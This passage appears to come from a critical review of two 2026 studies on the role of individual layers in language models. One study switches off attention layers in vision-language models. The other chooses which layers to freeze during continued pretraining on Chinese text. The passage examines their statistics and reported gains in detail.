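A layer can also make a model worse at a task. In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) switched off the attention part of one layer at a time in models that answer questions about images. Switching off attention in a suitable layer of the 32-layer LLaVA-Next improved performance by more than 5% on 54.1% of the tasks in a college-level test. Switching off a feed-forward part ruined the output, so these results concern only attention.

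The best of 32 attempts will often come out ahead by chance, so Liu and colleagues also chose the layer using 10, 15 or 20 questions and tested it on the rest. Their largest gain was 16.6 percentage points, for Qwen-VL on questions about maps. The published percentages fit a test of 42 questions, in which case the gain was seven more correct answers. The gain was also unstable, falling to 2.4 points when they used 10 questions to choose the layer and to zero when they used 20.

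LLaVA-Next's gain on one kind of reasoning about images is more convincing, because it was 4.2 to 4.3 points with all three selection sets, on a test that appears to have more than 200 questions. Over ten tasks, LLaVA-Next gained an average of 2.7 to 5.4 points, while Qwen-VL's average result ranged from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 0.3. These averages overstate the benefit, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which the original model did poorly and left out those where switching off any layer did harm.

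The pattern across tasks is better evidence that the important layers depend on the task. For nearly 100 tasks, researchers recorded how accuracy changed when they switched off each layer, giving each task a profile. Tasks that need similar skills, such as arithmetic and geometry, tended to have similar profiles. If the differences between layers were only noise, we would not expect related tasks to have similar profiles.

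### Choosing which layers to train

Developers often adapt an existing model to a new language or subject by training it on more text (continued pretraining). Updating only some layers takes less compute. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two layer profiles to decide which layers to update and which to freeze. They computed both profiles on short prompts containing example word pairs, followed by a word whose opposite the model must give.

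The first profile uses the logit lens to find the probability $p_l$, after each layer $l$, of the word that the model finally chooses. A layer's score is the relative change in this probability:

$$T_l = \frac{\lvert p_l - p_{l-1} \rvert}{p_l + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For the second profile, Wu and colleagues set the hidden states of the examples to zero after layer $l$, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the output changed. They plotted how sharply this effect changed between adjacent layers. In Qwen3 models, the first profile was highest in deep layers and the second in shallow ones. They conclude that deep layers carry out tasks and should stay frozen, while shallow layers are sensitive and suitable for training.

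Neither profile measures what happens when training changes a layer's weights. The first tracks the final word through the logit lens, which tends to favour late layers for any task. It also treats rises and falls unequally, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.8 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 4. The second shows how deep into the network the model still depends on the examples' hidden states. Deleting those states has little effect once the last token has collected their information, whether or not the model would still work with new weights in the deeper layers.

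The training experiment tests the rule more directly. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text in three ways and tested the resulting models on C-Eval and CMMLU, two Chinese knowledge tests. The table shows accuracy measured by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the answer options. Scores were similar when the models wrote out their answers.

| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU | Training time |
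|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.32% | 25.27% | 141 hours |
| Deep half only | 25.55% | 25.61% | 112 hours |
| Shallow half only | 29.55% | 28.42% | 107 hours |

Training the shallow half gave the best scores and took 24% less time than training every layer. The paper reports an average relative gain of 15.72% over training the deep half, across both tests. But that figure matches the gain on C-Eval alone, and the average across the four published comparisons is 13.7%.

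The larger problem is that two of the three models scored close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and the best scored only a few points higher. Wu and colleagues give no score for the model before the extra training, so all three versions may have become worse, with the shallow-trained one losing less. They report a standard deviation of zero over five repetitions, but they repeated only the test, which gives the same result every time for the same model. With one training run per strategy, we can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs.

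Their sample outputs are also inconclusive. In one that they list among the good cases, the shallow-trained model continues "Beijing is the capital of China, while Shanghai is" with "The capital of China after 1949".
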